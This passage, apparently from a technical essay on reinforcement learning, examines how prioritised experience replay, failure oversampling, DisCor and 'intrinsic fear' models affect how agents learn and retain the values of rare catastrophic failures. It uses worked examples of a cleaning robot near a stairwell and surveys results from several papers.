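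The agents clipped their TD errors as well as their rewards, so a fall with a reward of −100 would get no more priority than any other transition with a TD error of 1.

### The loss that the agent really minimises

Prioritised replay has an equivalent in uniform sampling with a different loss. Suppose the agent minimises squared error, all priorities are up to date and $\epsilon$ is negligible. Its average update is then

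$$\sum_i P(i)\,w_i\,\delta_i\nabla Q_i \;\propto\; \sum_i |\delta_i|^{\alpha}\,|\delta_i|^{-\alpha\beta}\,\delta_i\nabla Q_i$$

The first factor comes from the sampling, the second from the importance weights and the third from the squared error. Together they have size $|\delta_i|^{1+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$, which is the gradient of a loss proportional to

$$\sum_i |\delta_i|^{\,2+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$$

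Without importance weights, prioritised replay minimises the absolute error raised to the power $2+\alpha$, which is the cube when sampling is fully proportional ($\alpha=1$). Full importance weights return the power to 2 for any $\alpha$. The Atari runs started with $\alpha=0.6$ and an importance-weight exponent of 0.4, which would give a power of 2.36.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, proved the cubic case and used it to explain why prioritised replay learns fast at first. Under squared error, an error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. Under the cubic loss, the rate is proportional to the square of its size, so errors above 1 shrink faster than under squared error and errors below 1 shrink more slowly. In their example, every error starts at 2, and the squared loss overtakes the cubic loss once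 the errors have fallen to about 0.57.

The higher power also changes which errors remain when a network can't fit every state. Under a cubic loss, an error of 50 in one state per million adds as much to the total as an error of 0.5 in every other state. Under squared error, the equivalent error is only 0.05. Cubic loss will therefore make such a network fit the rare state more closely, which is what we want for the stairs.

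Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether prioritised sampling still matters once the loss is right. They designed LAP, a corrected version of prioritised replay, and PAL, a loss that produces the same average update with uniform sampling. The two performed about equally well on five simulated robot tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, the baseline algorithm scored 6,437 on its own, 5,629 with ordinary prioritised replay, 7,856 with LAP and 8,266 with PAL. The gain came from the loss, and ordinary prioritisation gave no benefit.

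The results were different on Atari, where LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of ten games, by a median of 25%, but PAL did worse than ordinary prioritised replay in six. The order of replay does seem to matter there, perhaps because rewards are sparser and more delayed.

### When the failure was bad luck

If the robot steps forward at B, it always falls and the target is always −100. Every loss described so far has its minimum at −100 for that action, so prioritised replay can help the robot learn this value faster without making the value wrong. Prioritised replay can make the learned value wrong when the same action in the same state has different outcomes.

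Suppose another corridor has a loose ceiling. Walking through it earns a reward of 0, except that once in 1,000 passes a falling tile destroys the robot, for a reward of −1,000, so the true value of a pass is −1. If the robot replays each failure 100 times as often as each harmless pass and doesn't correct for this, failures make up $100/(100+999)$ of its training data, or 9.1%, and it learns a value of about −91.

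Prioritised replay has no fixed factor of 100. The learned value settles where the pull of the failures balances the pull of the harmless passes. With squared error, and writing $v$ for the estimated cost, that happens when

$$0.001\,(1000 - v)^{1+\alpha-\alpha\beta} = 0.999\,v^{\,1+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$$

The table gives the solutions for a buffer in which exactly one pass in 1,000 is a failure. It also includes the Huber loss, which DQN implementations traditionally use. This loss is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so larger errors produce no larger a gradient than an error of 1.

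| How the robot trains | Value it learns for the corridor |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, squared error | −1 |
| Failures drawn 100 times too often, no correction | −91 |
| Prioritised, $\alpha = 1$, no importance weights | −31 |
| Prioritised, $\alpha = 0.6$, no importance weights | −13 |
| Prioritised, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ | −6 |
| Prioritised, full importance weights | −1 |
| Uniform sampling, Huber loss | −0.001 |
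| LAP, $\alpha = 0.6$ | −0.06 |

A robot that uses prioritised replay without full importance-sampling weights would accept a detour that lowers its return by 5 to avoid a risk with an expected loss of 1. Bootstrapping would spread this overestimate to every state that leads to the corridor. With the Huber loss, the robot instead underestimates the danger and treats the corridor as having almost no risk. LAP removes the bias towards outliers by keeping the power of the loss at 2 or below. This makes learning more robust if the outliers are estimation errors, but here the outlier accounts for all of the danger.

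*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) tested the first kind of mistake on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Whenever the agent earned a reward in training, it had a 2% chance of also losing 30 points. A small bonus the other 98% of the time kept the average reward unchanged. With ordinary prioritised replay, performance collapsed in four of the five games.

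Their remedy, SAMPLE, still uses priority to choose which situations to revisit. Unlike prioritised replay, it doesn't use priority to choose which of the recorded outcomes to learn from. It draws a transition by priority, then swaps it for a random one with the same state and action. The agent may still replay the loose corridor more often, but only one in 1,000 of those replays ends in a falling tile.

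| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

The scores are average returns over training, on the unmodified games. SAMPLE repaired most of the damage, but it did not clearly beat uniform replay in any game and lost to it in Freeway. In two of three simpler environments, using full importance weights from the start largely closed the gap between SAMPLE and ordinary prioritised replay, so they are the easier fix to try first. However, implementations usually divide the weights by the largest one in the batch for stability, which changes the average update and makes the correction inexact.

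SAMPLE also has to identify transitions that share a state. For images, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof grouped screens with a separately trained encoder and warned that it can put screens with different outcomes in the same group. If the encoder grouped B with an ordinary stretch of corridor, the robot would often replay a harmless step instead of its fall.

### When the failure is missing from the record

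Even a perfect correction restores only the frequencies in the buffer, which may differ from those in the world. After 1,000 passes through the loose corridor, a robot has a probability of $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ of never having been hit by a falling tile. If it has never been hit, its estimate is 0, and no way of sampling the buffer can improve that. If it has been hit twice, a correct average over the buffer gives −2. The typical error after 1,000 passes is about 1, as large as the value being estimated, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100,000 passes.

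Frank and colleagues avoid both problems by changing how often failures happen, in a simulator, and correcting for the change with known probabilities. If a rare event has true probability $\varepsilon$ and the simulator produces it with probability $\hat\varepsilon$, each target gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the event happens} \\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

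If the simulator drops a tile on half of all passes, a hit counts as $-1000 \times 0.001/0.5 = -2$ and a harmless pass counts as 0, so the average is −1, the correct value. After 1,000 simulated passes the typical error is about 0.03, compared with 1 when tiles fall at the natural rate.

Their algorithm also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ as it learns, simulating the event more often when it contributes more to a state's value. Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the right values when they are stored in a table, and to the same values as ordinary TD learning when they are represented by a linear function. In one test, they evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where a broken link was very costly. Some link failed on about 0.9% of days, and the algorithm settled on simulating failures on 15.5% of days. Ordinary TD learning eventually reached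 the same value, but slowly and with large swings.

The method requires the true probability of each rare event and a simulator that can change that probability, but no other knowledge of how the world works. Any error in the assumed probability carries over directly to the estimate. If tiles actually fall once in 500 passes, the robot's estimate is −1 but the true value is −2. The method also evaluates a fixed policy rather than improving one, and it is meant for events outside the agent's control, so it suits the falling ceiling tiles better than the stairs.

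Later work relaxes some of this for failures that build up over many steps. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) gives a reward of 1 for reaching a failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the probability of failure. It then learns to alter the simulated environment so that failures become frequent. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, learn a separate distortion for each state and combine several of them, because a system may fail in several ways. Both methods measure how often a given policy fails, which helps show whether a trained agent is still safe.

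The same weights could work in a replay buffer, but only if it contains at least one labelled failure. Someone who knows the true rate of that kind of failure can replay it as often as they like and scale its updates to match that rate.

### Is a large error worth learning from?

Prioritised replay treats a large TD error as a sign that the agent has something to learn. But an outcome that varies by chance keeps producing large errors even after the agent has learned all it can about it. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, show this with five levers whose rewards all average 2 but vary by different amounts. When TD error set the priorities, most of the replayed samples came from the noisiest lever and few from the steadiest.

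Their alternative, UPER, estimates two quantities for each transition with an ensemble of ten predictors. One, $\mathcal{E}$, is the error that more learning could remove, and the other, $\mathcal{A}$, is the noise that it could not. The priority is the information that the agent would gain:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{A}}\right)$$

On 57 Atari games, UPER had a higher median score than ordinary prioritised replay throughout training. It also beat an identical ensemble that used TD errors as priorities, so the ensemble alone doesn't explain the gain. Each result is an average over three runs. The improvement was very large in a few games, such as *Asterix*, and the losses in other games were mostly small.

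This looks like the right idea for avoidable failures. A fall at B always gives a reward of −100, so it has almost no noise, and any drift in its value should give it a high priority. UPER may not help much with chance failures. It computes $\mathcal{E}$ partly from the squared distance between the estimate and the target of the stored transition, which is huge for a falling tile however much the robot has learned. Suppose the robot has learned the exact odds in the loose corridor and its predictors all agree. By the formula, a recorded hit still has a priority of about 3.5 and a harmless pass about 0.0005, a ratio of 7,000 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 for plain TD errors. Dividing by the noise lowers the priority of the corridor as a whole, but makes hits dominate replay within it even more.

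A large error can also be real but make no difference to behaviour. Li, Lu and Miao (2021), in *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay*, define the value of replaying a transition as the resulting increase in the value of its state. They prove that in tabular Q-learning this is at most the step size times the TD error, and it can be far less. When the robot's estimate for "forward at B" is −19 and the truth is −100, the error is 81, but the robot turns back either way, so the replay has no value by this measure. The same would be true if the estimate had drifted up to 4.9, just below the 5 for turning back, even though one more increase could make the robot go forward and fall. Because the measure counts only immediate benefit, it misses replays that keep a safe margin, and TD error is the better guide here.

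Prioritised replay causes a further problem in agents with a separate policy network, or actor, which learns which actions to take from the value network's estimates. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that these estimates are often wrong where the TD error is large, which misleads the actor. They train the value network on transitions with large errors and the actor on transitions with small ones, and also train both on some uniformly drawn data to keep them consistent. Their method outperformed ordinary prioritised replay on every continuous-control task they tried.

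### Priorities that are out of date

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows its current errors, but it recalculates each error only when it replays that transition, and every update since then may have changed it. Pan and colleagues compared this usual method with one that recalculates every priority after every batch. On a curve-fitting task, the usual method did much worse than full recalculation and even worse than uniform sampling. Full recalculation also did clearly better on Mountain Car, with a small network chosen so that each update would disturb many other values. With a buffer of a million transitions, full recalculation normally takes too much computation to be practical.

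Stale priorities are a serious weakness for the robot. Once it has learned about the stairs, its errors on the 20 danger transitions are small, perhaps 0.01 against a typical 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it then draws one of these transitions about every 6,200 updates, a quarter as often as under uniform replay. Meanwhile, training on other transitions can raise the value of "forward at B", but the stored priorities of the danger transitions don't change until the robot replays them.

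Suppose the robot eventually draws one of the 20 danger transitions and finds an error of 5. That transition's priority jumps, but the other 19 keep their old priorities, so the robot still draws a danger transition only about once every 2,000 updates, less often than with uniform sampling. If it found the same error in all 20, the rate would rise to once every 150 updates. Prioritised replay can respond strongly to forgetting, but only after the robot redraws the forgotten transitions and finds their new errors, which takes longer the better it had once learned them.

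Pan and colleagues are also concerned that a buffer covers only the states the agent has visited. In their simple grid world, it left large areas almost empty. When they cut the training set for the curve-fitting task to 400 examples, prioritised replay lost most of its advantage even with fully updated priorities. Their own method uses a model of the environment to search for states where the current TD error is high, whether or not the agent has visited them, and trains on simulated transitions from those states. It consistently beat prioritised replay on four small control tasks, mostly with a perfect model. Such a search could in principle find a drifting value at the stairs without waiting for replay to sample a transition from there, provided the model still predicts the fall.

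Schaul and colleagues had suggested a simpler method in 2015. A transition's priority would get a bonus that grew the longer the transition went without a replay, so that the agent would check every one from time to time. They also thought that an agent choosing which memories to erase might have to protect some old ones "to prevent cycles". They left both ideas for later work.

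## Why may replaying failures more often not stabilise value learning?

Prioritised replay selects what the robot rehearses by the size of its errors, so the falls can drop out of its training once it has learned from them. A more direct method is to label the failures and keep replaying them often. Lipton and colleagues tried this on their small games by sampling catastrophic states preferentially, and the agent did no better than a plain DQN.

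They report the result in a single sentence, without learning curves, a sampling rate or any other settings. We don't know how much more often they replayed failures, or whether they included the steps that led up to each one. They add that "the notion of a danger zone" seems to be necessary, meaning that the agent must also learn to avoid the states around a failure. They did not test this conjecture by varying how they replayed the failures.

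One unreported experiment is weak evidence, but there are good reasons to expect such a result. A short chain of states is enough to show some of them.

### A penalty that stays on the last square

Suppose the robot cleans a corridor of five squares that leads to the stairwell, and the floor gets dustier towards the stairs. Arriving on square 1 earns 1 point, arriving on square 2 earns 2, and so on up to 5. Backing up from square 1 leaves the robot where it is, for 1 point. Stepping forward from square 5 is a fall, which costs 100 points and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan is to go to square 5 and then move back and forth between squares 4 and 5. The correct Q-values are:

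| Square | Forward | Back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| 5 | −100 | 44.7 |

The penalty affects only one of these ten values. As with square A in the first stairwell example, the target for the step before the edge does not include the fall penalty, so "forward at 4" would still be worth 45.3 even if the penalty were a million points. Replaying falls more often can help the robot learn and retain the −100, but it cannot give square 5 a low value.

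That is correct for a robot that never makes a mistake, but a DQN agent normally takes some of its steps at random. If 5% of the robot's steps go the wrong way, it falls on 5% of its visits to square 5, or about once every 40 steps. If it turned back at square 4 instead, it would fall only after two wrong moves in a row, about once every 800 steps. With these mistakes included, the cautious robot can expect 33.2 points from square 4, and the robot at the edge only 17.8. Q-learning still gives the edge a higher value, because it calculates its targets as if the robot will choose the best action at every later step.

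An exploring agent that perfectly remembered the last step would therefore still fail at a steady rate, which is the pattern Lipton and colleagues saw. The arithmetic is certain, but its link to their result is only an inference. It can't be the whole explanation, because their Adventure Seeker agent came to move right from every position, whereas an agent that remembered the value of the last step would have turned back at the edge.

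The penalty does spread backwards when every available action leads to failure. If both actions at square 5 led to a fall, the better of them would be worth −100, and the value of moving to square 5 would drop too. Cart-Pole has many states like this, because once the pole has tipped far enough, it will fall whatever the agent does. In some of their other Cart-Pole runs, Lipton and colleagues found that a warning limited to the last five moves came too late for the agent to correct its course. Replaying only the final step of such a failure trains the agent on a choice that can no longer change the outcome. The low value still has to spread back, one step at a time, through earlier transitions that the agent replays no more often than before.

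### High ground beside a cliff

A lookup table can store 45.3 and −100 separately, but a network has to produce both from the same parameters. To show why this is difficult, I replace the network with a straight line that gives the value of "forward" on each square. The table below shows the best-fitting line when every target is correct. The weight of the fall is relative to a weight of 1 for each of the other four forward steps, and I leave the values of "back" correct throughout.

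| Weight of the fall | Forward at 1 | Forward at 4 | Forward at 5 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 40.9 | 45.3 | −100 | Turns back at 5 |
| 0 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 47.2 | Falls |
| 0.01 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 45.0 | Falls |
| 0.02 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 | Turns back at 4 |
| 0.1 | 47.8 | 32.9 | 28.0 | Turns back at 3 |
| 1 | 70.8 | −13.1 | −41.1 | Turns back at 3 |
| 10 | 87.4 | −46.3 | −90.8 | Turns back at 3 |

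With no falls in the data, the line keeps rising past the edge and the robot walks off. Giving the fall more weight tilts the line downwards. The value at square 5 becomes more accurate, but the value at square 4 drops far below the truth and the value at square 1 rises far above it, so no weight makes the values at all the squares accurate.

The robot's behaviour also changes abruptly between weights of 0.01 and 0.02. If the share of falls in its training data fluctuates around that range, the robot will alternate between a safe policy and a fatal one.

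Above that level, however, replaying failures more often makes the robot too cautious rather than reckless. It stays well away from the stairs, moving between squares 2 and 3, and earns 2.5 points a step instead of 4.5. Spillover alone should therefore reduce the reward. Lipton and colleagues reported that an agent did no better than DQN, but not whether it kept falling or stopped earning reward. A real network can also fit curves that a straight line can't, so its errors should be smaller and closer to the edge. The claim that spillover occurred in Adventure Seeker is an inference.

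### The other targets still move

The line above had correct targets to fit, but a Q-learner's bootstrapped targets would contain the errors that the extra weight has caused.

Suppose the robot fits one line for "forward" and one for "back", computes new targets from them, and repeats this until the lines settle. If it never trains on a fall, the value of "forward at 5" rises to 150, as if the corridor and its dust never ended. If it trains on the fall as often as on every other step, the value of "forward at 1" climbs to about 213, and the robot moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2. No action in the corridor is worth more than 45.3. The target for the fall stayed at −100 throughout, so the inflation came from the other nine targets. The tilted line overvalued square 1, and bootstrapping passed the excess on to the neighbouring squares.

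This is an extreme case, but experiments with deep networks point the same way. Van Hasselt and colleagues varied how strongly their Atari agents prioritised transitions with large TD errors, from not at all to sampling by the square of the error. Stronger prioritisation led to more soft divergence. They had predicted this, because prioritisation moves the training data further from the states that the agent's policy visits. Their agents prioritised large errors of every kind, so the finding applies to labelled failures only by analogy.

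### Visiting a state without correcting it

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) argue in *DisCor* that Q-learning often lacks "corrective feedback", the process by which an agent corrects overvalued actions by taking them. This feedback works when the target is the true outcome. If the target includes another estimate that is wrong, the agent can visit a state many times and train that state's value towards the wrong number every time.

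Their example is a tree with seven states: a root, two branches and four leaves. The agent chooses left or right at each level, and the rewards come only at the leaves, where the episode ends. The agent passes through the root in every episode but reaches any given leaf in only some of them, so the leaf values are the slowest to become correct, although every value above depends on them. The function approximator also treats some states as alike, so an update towards a wrong target at one state can spoil a correct value at another. If the agent trains on the leaves first and works upwards, it makes few wrong updates and converges within a few rounds.

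Kumar and colleagues measured the effect in small environments where they could compute the true values. They gave the learner every transition, so poor exploration could not be the cause. For long periods, the states the policy visited most tended to be those where the error was growing. A learner trained on true outcomes showed the opposite pattern until it had converged. Q-learning got stuck at a bad solution less often with a replay buffer than with data from the current policy alone, but it was still unstable. It sometimes deteriorated after reaching nearly the best possible returns.

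They also proved that in a certain family of trees with $H$ levels, Q-learning needs a number of updates that grows at least as fast as $\gamma^{-H}$, even if its features can represent the right answer almost perfectly. The proof covers both current and replayed data. The growth is exponential, but it matters only when the tree is deep or the discount factor is low. At 100 levels, $\gamma^{-H}$ is only 2.7 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but about 38,000 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

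To restore the feedback, Kumar and colleagues derived the training distribution that would reduce the true error fastest:

$$p_k(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-|Q_k - Q^*|\right)\,\left|Q_k - \mathcal{B}^*Q_{k-1}\right|$$

Here $Q^*$ is the true value, $Q_k$ is the estimate after the update, and $\mathcal{B}^*Q_{k-1}$ is the bootstrapped target. A transition should have a high sampling probability if its TD error is large and the update would bring its estimated value close to $Q^*$. Prioritised replay uses only the size of the error, so it also samples transitions more often when their errors are large because their targets are wrong.

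Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so their algorithm, DisCor, trains a second network $\Delta$ to estimate the accumulated error. The target for $\Delta(s,a)$ is the present TD error plus $\gamma$ times the value of $\Delta$ for the next state and action. Each transition in a batch then gets the weight

$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how strict the weighting is. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 10$, and the next state's value is off by about 20. The weight is then $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.17$. A recorded fall has no next value, so its weight is 1.

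This gives some support for replaying failures more often. A fall is like a leaf of the tree, since its target is always correct and the agent seldom visits it. But oversampling the last step alone corrects only that step's value, and the correction still has to move back through the earlier steps, one at a time.

DisCor improved on ordinary training in most of the paper's experiments. On a benchmark in which one simulated robot arm learns ten tasks together, its success rate was 50% higher than SAC's, the algorithm it builds on. After 500,000 steps, it was making progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for SAC. On six separate arm tasks, it usually learned faster or ended with a higher success rate, while prioritised replay performed poorly. The gains on standard locomotion tasks were small.

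None of these tests involved a rare catastrophe, and DisCor might not help much with one, because it reweights transitions only after drawing them from an ordinary buffer. If the robot draws a fall once in 1,560 updates, DisCor gives that fall its full weight, but the next one still comes about 1,560 updates later. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also note that the usual importance weights aim to restore the frequencies in the buffer, whereas DisCor deliberately departs from those frequencies. It could therefore distort the estimated probability of a failure that happens by chance.

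### A long chain, with and without a network

*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test of these mechanisms. Its main environment is a chain of 50 states. The agent starts at the left end and moves left or right until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching that end and zero for every other step. The rare event is a success rather than a failure, but the learning problem is similar because the agent has to spread information from one informative step to the many states before it.

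They compared uniform replay with three kinds of prioritised replay:

- the standard method of Schaul and colleagues, with its importance weights
- a stripped-down version, which samples in proportion to the TD error and corrects for nothing
- a version called EPER, which uses a learned estimate of the expected TD error, so that one lucky or unlucky outcome does not set the priority

In one set of experiments, the agent only had to estimate the values of a policy that moved at random. When those values were stored in a table, all three prioritised methods needed less data to learn than uniform replay. The stripped-down version concentrated first on the rewarding step, then on the states just before it, and so on back along the chain. DisCor tries to produce this order, and here the TD errors alone produced it.

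With a small neural network, the advantage shrank, and the stripped-down version's error rose sharply early in training before falling to the level of the others. Panahi and colleagues suggest that it replayed the final step so often that the network overestimated the values of nearby states. Those overestimates created new TD errors, which led to more replay, and the overestimation spread along the chain.

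To test this explanation, they slowed down bootstrapping. The spike was large without a target network and smaller with one refreshed every 100 steps. With a refresh every 500 steps, the learned values looked much like those in the table. This is good evidence that the spike needs both bootstrapping and a network that generalises. However, a target network that changes slowly also slows the spread of correct values. Even with the slowest updates, the stripped-down version was only slightly better than uniform replay.

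Two other fixes helped when values were stored in a table but not when a network estimated them. One prevented the same transition from appearing more than once in a batch. The other recomputed all the stored priorities every 10 or 1,000 steps, but this did not shrink the spike in the network. Pan and colleagues found more benefit from recomputing priorities on Mountain Car, perhaps partly because their network was deliberately small.

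The gains in estimating values did not carry over to choosing actions. When the agent had to choose its own actions along the same chain, uniform replay with a table did at least as well as any of the three prioritised methods. With networks, the results overlapped too much to tell the methods apart after 50 runs. No form of prioritisation learned faster than uniform replay on Mountain Car, Acrobot, Cart-Pole or Cliffworld, with 100 runs of each method. The smaller *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) found much the same on Cart-Pole, where prioritised replay was slightly more efficient but no more accurate, and took about two minutes to run, compared with 20 seconds for uniform replay.

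Cliffworld is the most relevant of these tasks. The agent crosses a grid to a goal, and the shortest path runs close to a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The average curves were similar across methods, but the individual runs differed. With uniform replay, agents that had already learned the task still did very badly from time to time, even late in training. The standard and stripped-down prioritised methods had fewer of these collapses, and the versions based on expected error had the fewest.

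This result counts against the idea that extra replay of surprising events is useless or harmful, but it rests on plots of single runs, and Panahi and colleagues say only that the expected-error versions appear more stable. A lack of falls in the data is also unlikely to have caused the collapses. The agents took a random action on 10% of their steps, so one that walked along the edge would step off it by accident on about 2.5% of them. A buffer of 10,000 such steps would contain about 250 falls. A fall in Cliffworld does not end the episode, so its target includes the estimated value of starting again and changes whenever that estimate does. These falls therefore lack the fixed target that makes a recorded fall so useful to the robot.

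### Repeating an example does not add one

Replaying failures more often has the same average effect on the gradient as weighting them more heavily in the loss, and there is some evidence that this effect fades during training in deep networks.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs. They weighted errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other, with the heavier weight on cats in some networks and on dogs in others. Early in training, networks penalised more heavily for missing a dog labelled more images as dogs, as expected. This effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed with one another on 82% of the test images, about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).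 The effect also disappeared in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same, but only after more than 100 passes, far more than the usual three or four for such a model.

The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. It then has no trade-off to make between the classes, and its boundary depends on where the examples are rather than on how much each one counts. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the effect theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Penalising large weights in the network (L2 regularisation) and batch normalisation each restored some of the importance weights' influence, but dropout did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the amount restored depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights.

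Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the networks favoured the class with more examples, and giving the rarer class more weight did not correct this. For the robot, this suggests that 20 recorded falls replayed 50 times as often may be no substitute for 1,000 different falls.

The results from photographs may not fully apply to value learning. The argument about trade-offs does carry over. In the earlier example with two weights, one pair of weights exactly fits the values of both the corridor and the danger state, so each state's share of the data affects only how quickly the learner finds that pair. But a Q-learner's targets keep changing, so it may never reach the stage at which those shares stop mattering. Extra replay of failures could then keep helping for as long as the agent is learning, which is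 when the robot needs it. Nobody seems to have measured this for rare failures in Q-learning.

### Old failures and new ones

The robot's recorded falls date from when it was clumsy. If it now approaches the stairs differently, perhaps faster or while carrying something, the old records may not cover the mistakes it is about to make. This can hardly matter in Adventure Seeker, because the state is a single number and a step off the top is the same however skilled the agent is. It might matter in Cart-Pole, where the state has four numbers and the agent can fail in four ways, by dropping the pole to either side or by running the cart off either end of the track. An agent that has stopped dropping the pole may start to drift off the track, and replaying dropped poles would teach it little about that. Lipton and colleagues did not investigate this, so it remains a guess.

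Recent work on robot navigation gives this idea some indirect support. Normally, a simulated robot that hits something restarts immediately from a new point. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the robot stay where it was and try again until it had used up a fixed budget of collisions. The replay buffer could then collect more failures from the current policy, in places the robot found difficult. Each collision had a penalty of 10 and counted as final, so its target contained no bootstrapped value. They also left out the first successful step after each collision, so that later progress could not raise the estimated value of the place where the robot crashed.

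With a budget of two collisions, the share of trips that ended at the goal rose from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on a map the robot had not seen, averaged over 10 training runs. Small budgets gave the most consistent gains. Wang and colleagues explain that a robot stuck against an obstacle can fill its buffer with nearly identical collisions, so they tried storing a collision only if the robot's heading had changed by more than a set angle. With this filter, the rate on the new map was 81%, barely above the 80% without it.

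This is the most favourable recent result for training on more failures, but the experiment did not test replaying old ones. The robot also got more practice at steering near obstacles, which may have helped as much as the collisions did. And it was still learning to navigate, whereas the Sisyphean problem begins after an agent has learned to avoid a failure.

More experience of failure might also have helped in a study by Pan and colleagues, who trained agents to drive through a simulated roundabout, with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. Agents with uniform or prioritised replay earned about as much reward as agents that also trained on states found with a learned model of the environment, but the replay-only agents drove faster and crashed more. Pan and colleagues suggest that prioritised replay may not have supplied enough crashes to learn from, but they did not test this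 by adding crashes to the buffer.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) reports a smaller favourable result. Favouring transitions with large TD errors made PPO learn faster in FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must avoid holes in the ice. Because the agent used PPO, the errors were up to date and the failures came from the current policy. The paper attributes the success to the game's few states and simple rewards.

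Other researchers have worried about training on too many failures. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a robot that succeeded in only 2–5% of its early attempts. Its designers kept successful episodes in a separate buffer and drew a fifth of each batch from it, so that failed attempts would not dominate the updates. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that when a robot learns from a fixed set of recordings, treating collisions and successes alike can make it too cautious or unsafe. The straight-line robot showed both faults, depending on the weight given to the fall in training.

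*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) proposes to choose transitions by how much they differ from the rest of the buffer, without labelling them as successes or failures. Rare events such as failed grasps would then be replayed more often, but a thousand copies of the same collision would not. A transition would also keep its priority after the agent had learned from it, which is an advantage over prioritising by TD error. But like the coverage rule for choosing what to store, this method could fail to select dangerous states that resemble a safe corridor.

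The clearest argument for oversampling failures comes from a task that does not involve learning values. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would fall within a set number of steps. They kept unsafe transitions in a separate buffer and drew a fixed share of every batch from it, so that the network would not forget them as falls became rarer. Each label is based on what happened next, so errors in the network's estimates cannot change it. The label also covers several steps before the fall, so the network learns to predict falls while the robot can still recover.

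## Does a separate model of danger work better?

Ju and colleagues' fall predictor resembles one that Lipton and colleagues built years earlier for Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole. Lipton's group gave a DQN agent a second network, the fear model, which takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that should be high if the agent is likely to fail within a few steps. In this method, which they called intrinsic fear, the agent subtracts a multiple of that number from its learning targets.

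### How intrinsic fear works

Besides its ordinary replay buffer, the agent keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer. When it fails, it puts the last $k_r$ states before the failure into the danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into the safe buffer. The number $k_r$ is called the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than $k_r$ states, they all count as dangerous. After every turn, the agent trains the fear model on a batch of half danger states, labeled 1, and half safe states, labeled 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep every danger state it records.

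The Q-network's target for a step into state $s'$ then becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F$ is the fear model and $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. If $s'$ is the catastrophe itself, the target is $r-\lambda$. Lipton and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero, because training was more stable that way.

In the five-square corridor, where arriving on a square earns its number in points, a penalty for being near the stairs can stop the robot from moving back and forth between squares 4 and 5, which no penalty for falling could do. Suppose that the fear model outputs 1 on square 5 and 0 on the others. From square 4, going forward now earns $5-\lambda$ points and going back earns 3. Either way, the robot's next move returns it to square 4, so any $\lambda$ above 2 makes it go back instead of forward. If 5% of its steps go wrong,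 it will then fall about once every 800 steps instead of once every 40.

The fear model keeps its danger states permanently, but the Q-network learns the penalty only when it trains on a step into a danger state. Those steps are stored in the ordinary replay buffer, where they can be overwritten. However, an agent can enter a danger state without failing. The robot that turns back at square 4 strays onto square 5 about once every 40 steps, so it gets about 20 penalties for every fall, and each one corrects its estimate for "forward at 4". An agent that stays well away from the danger zone can still forget the penalty, but it then has a chance to relearn it at the edge of the zone without failing.

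### Why balanced batches suit a classifier

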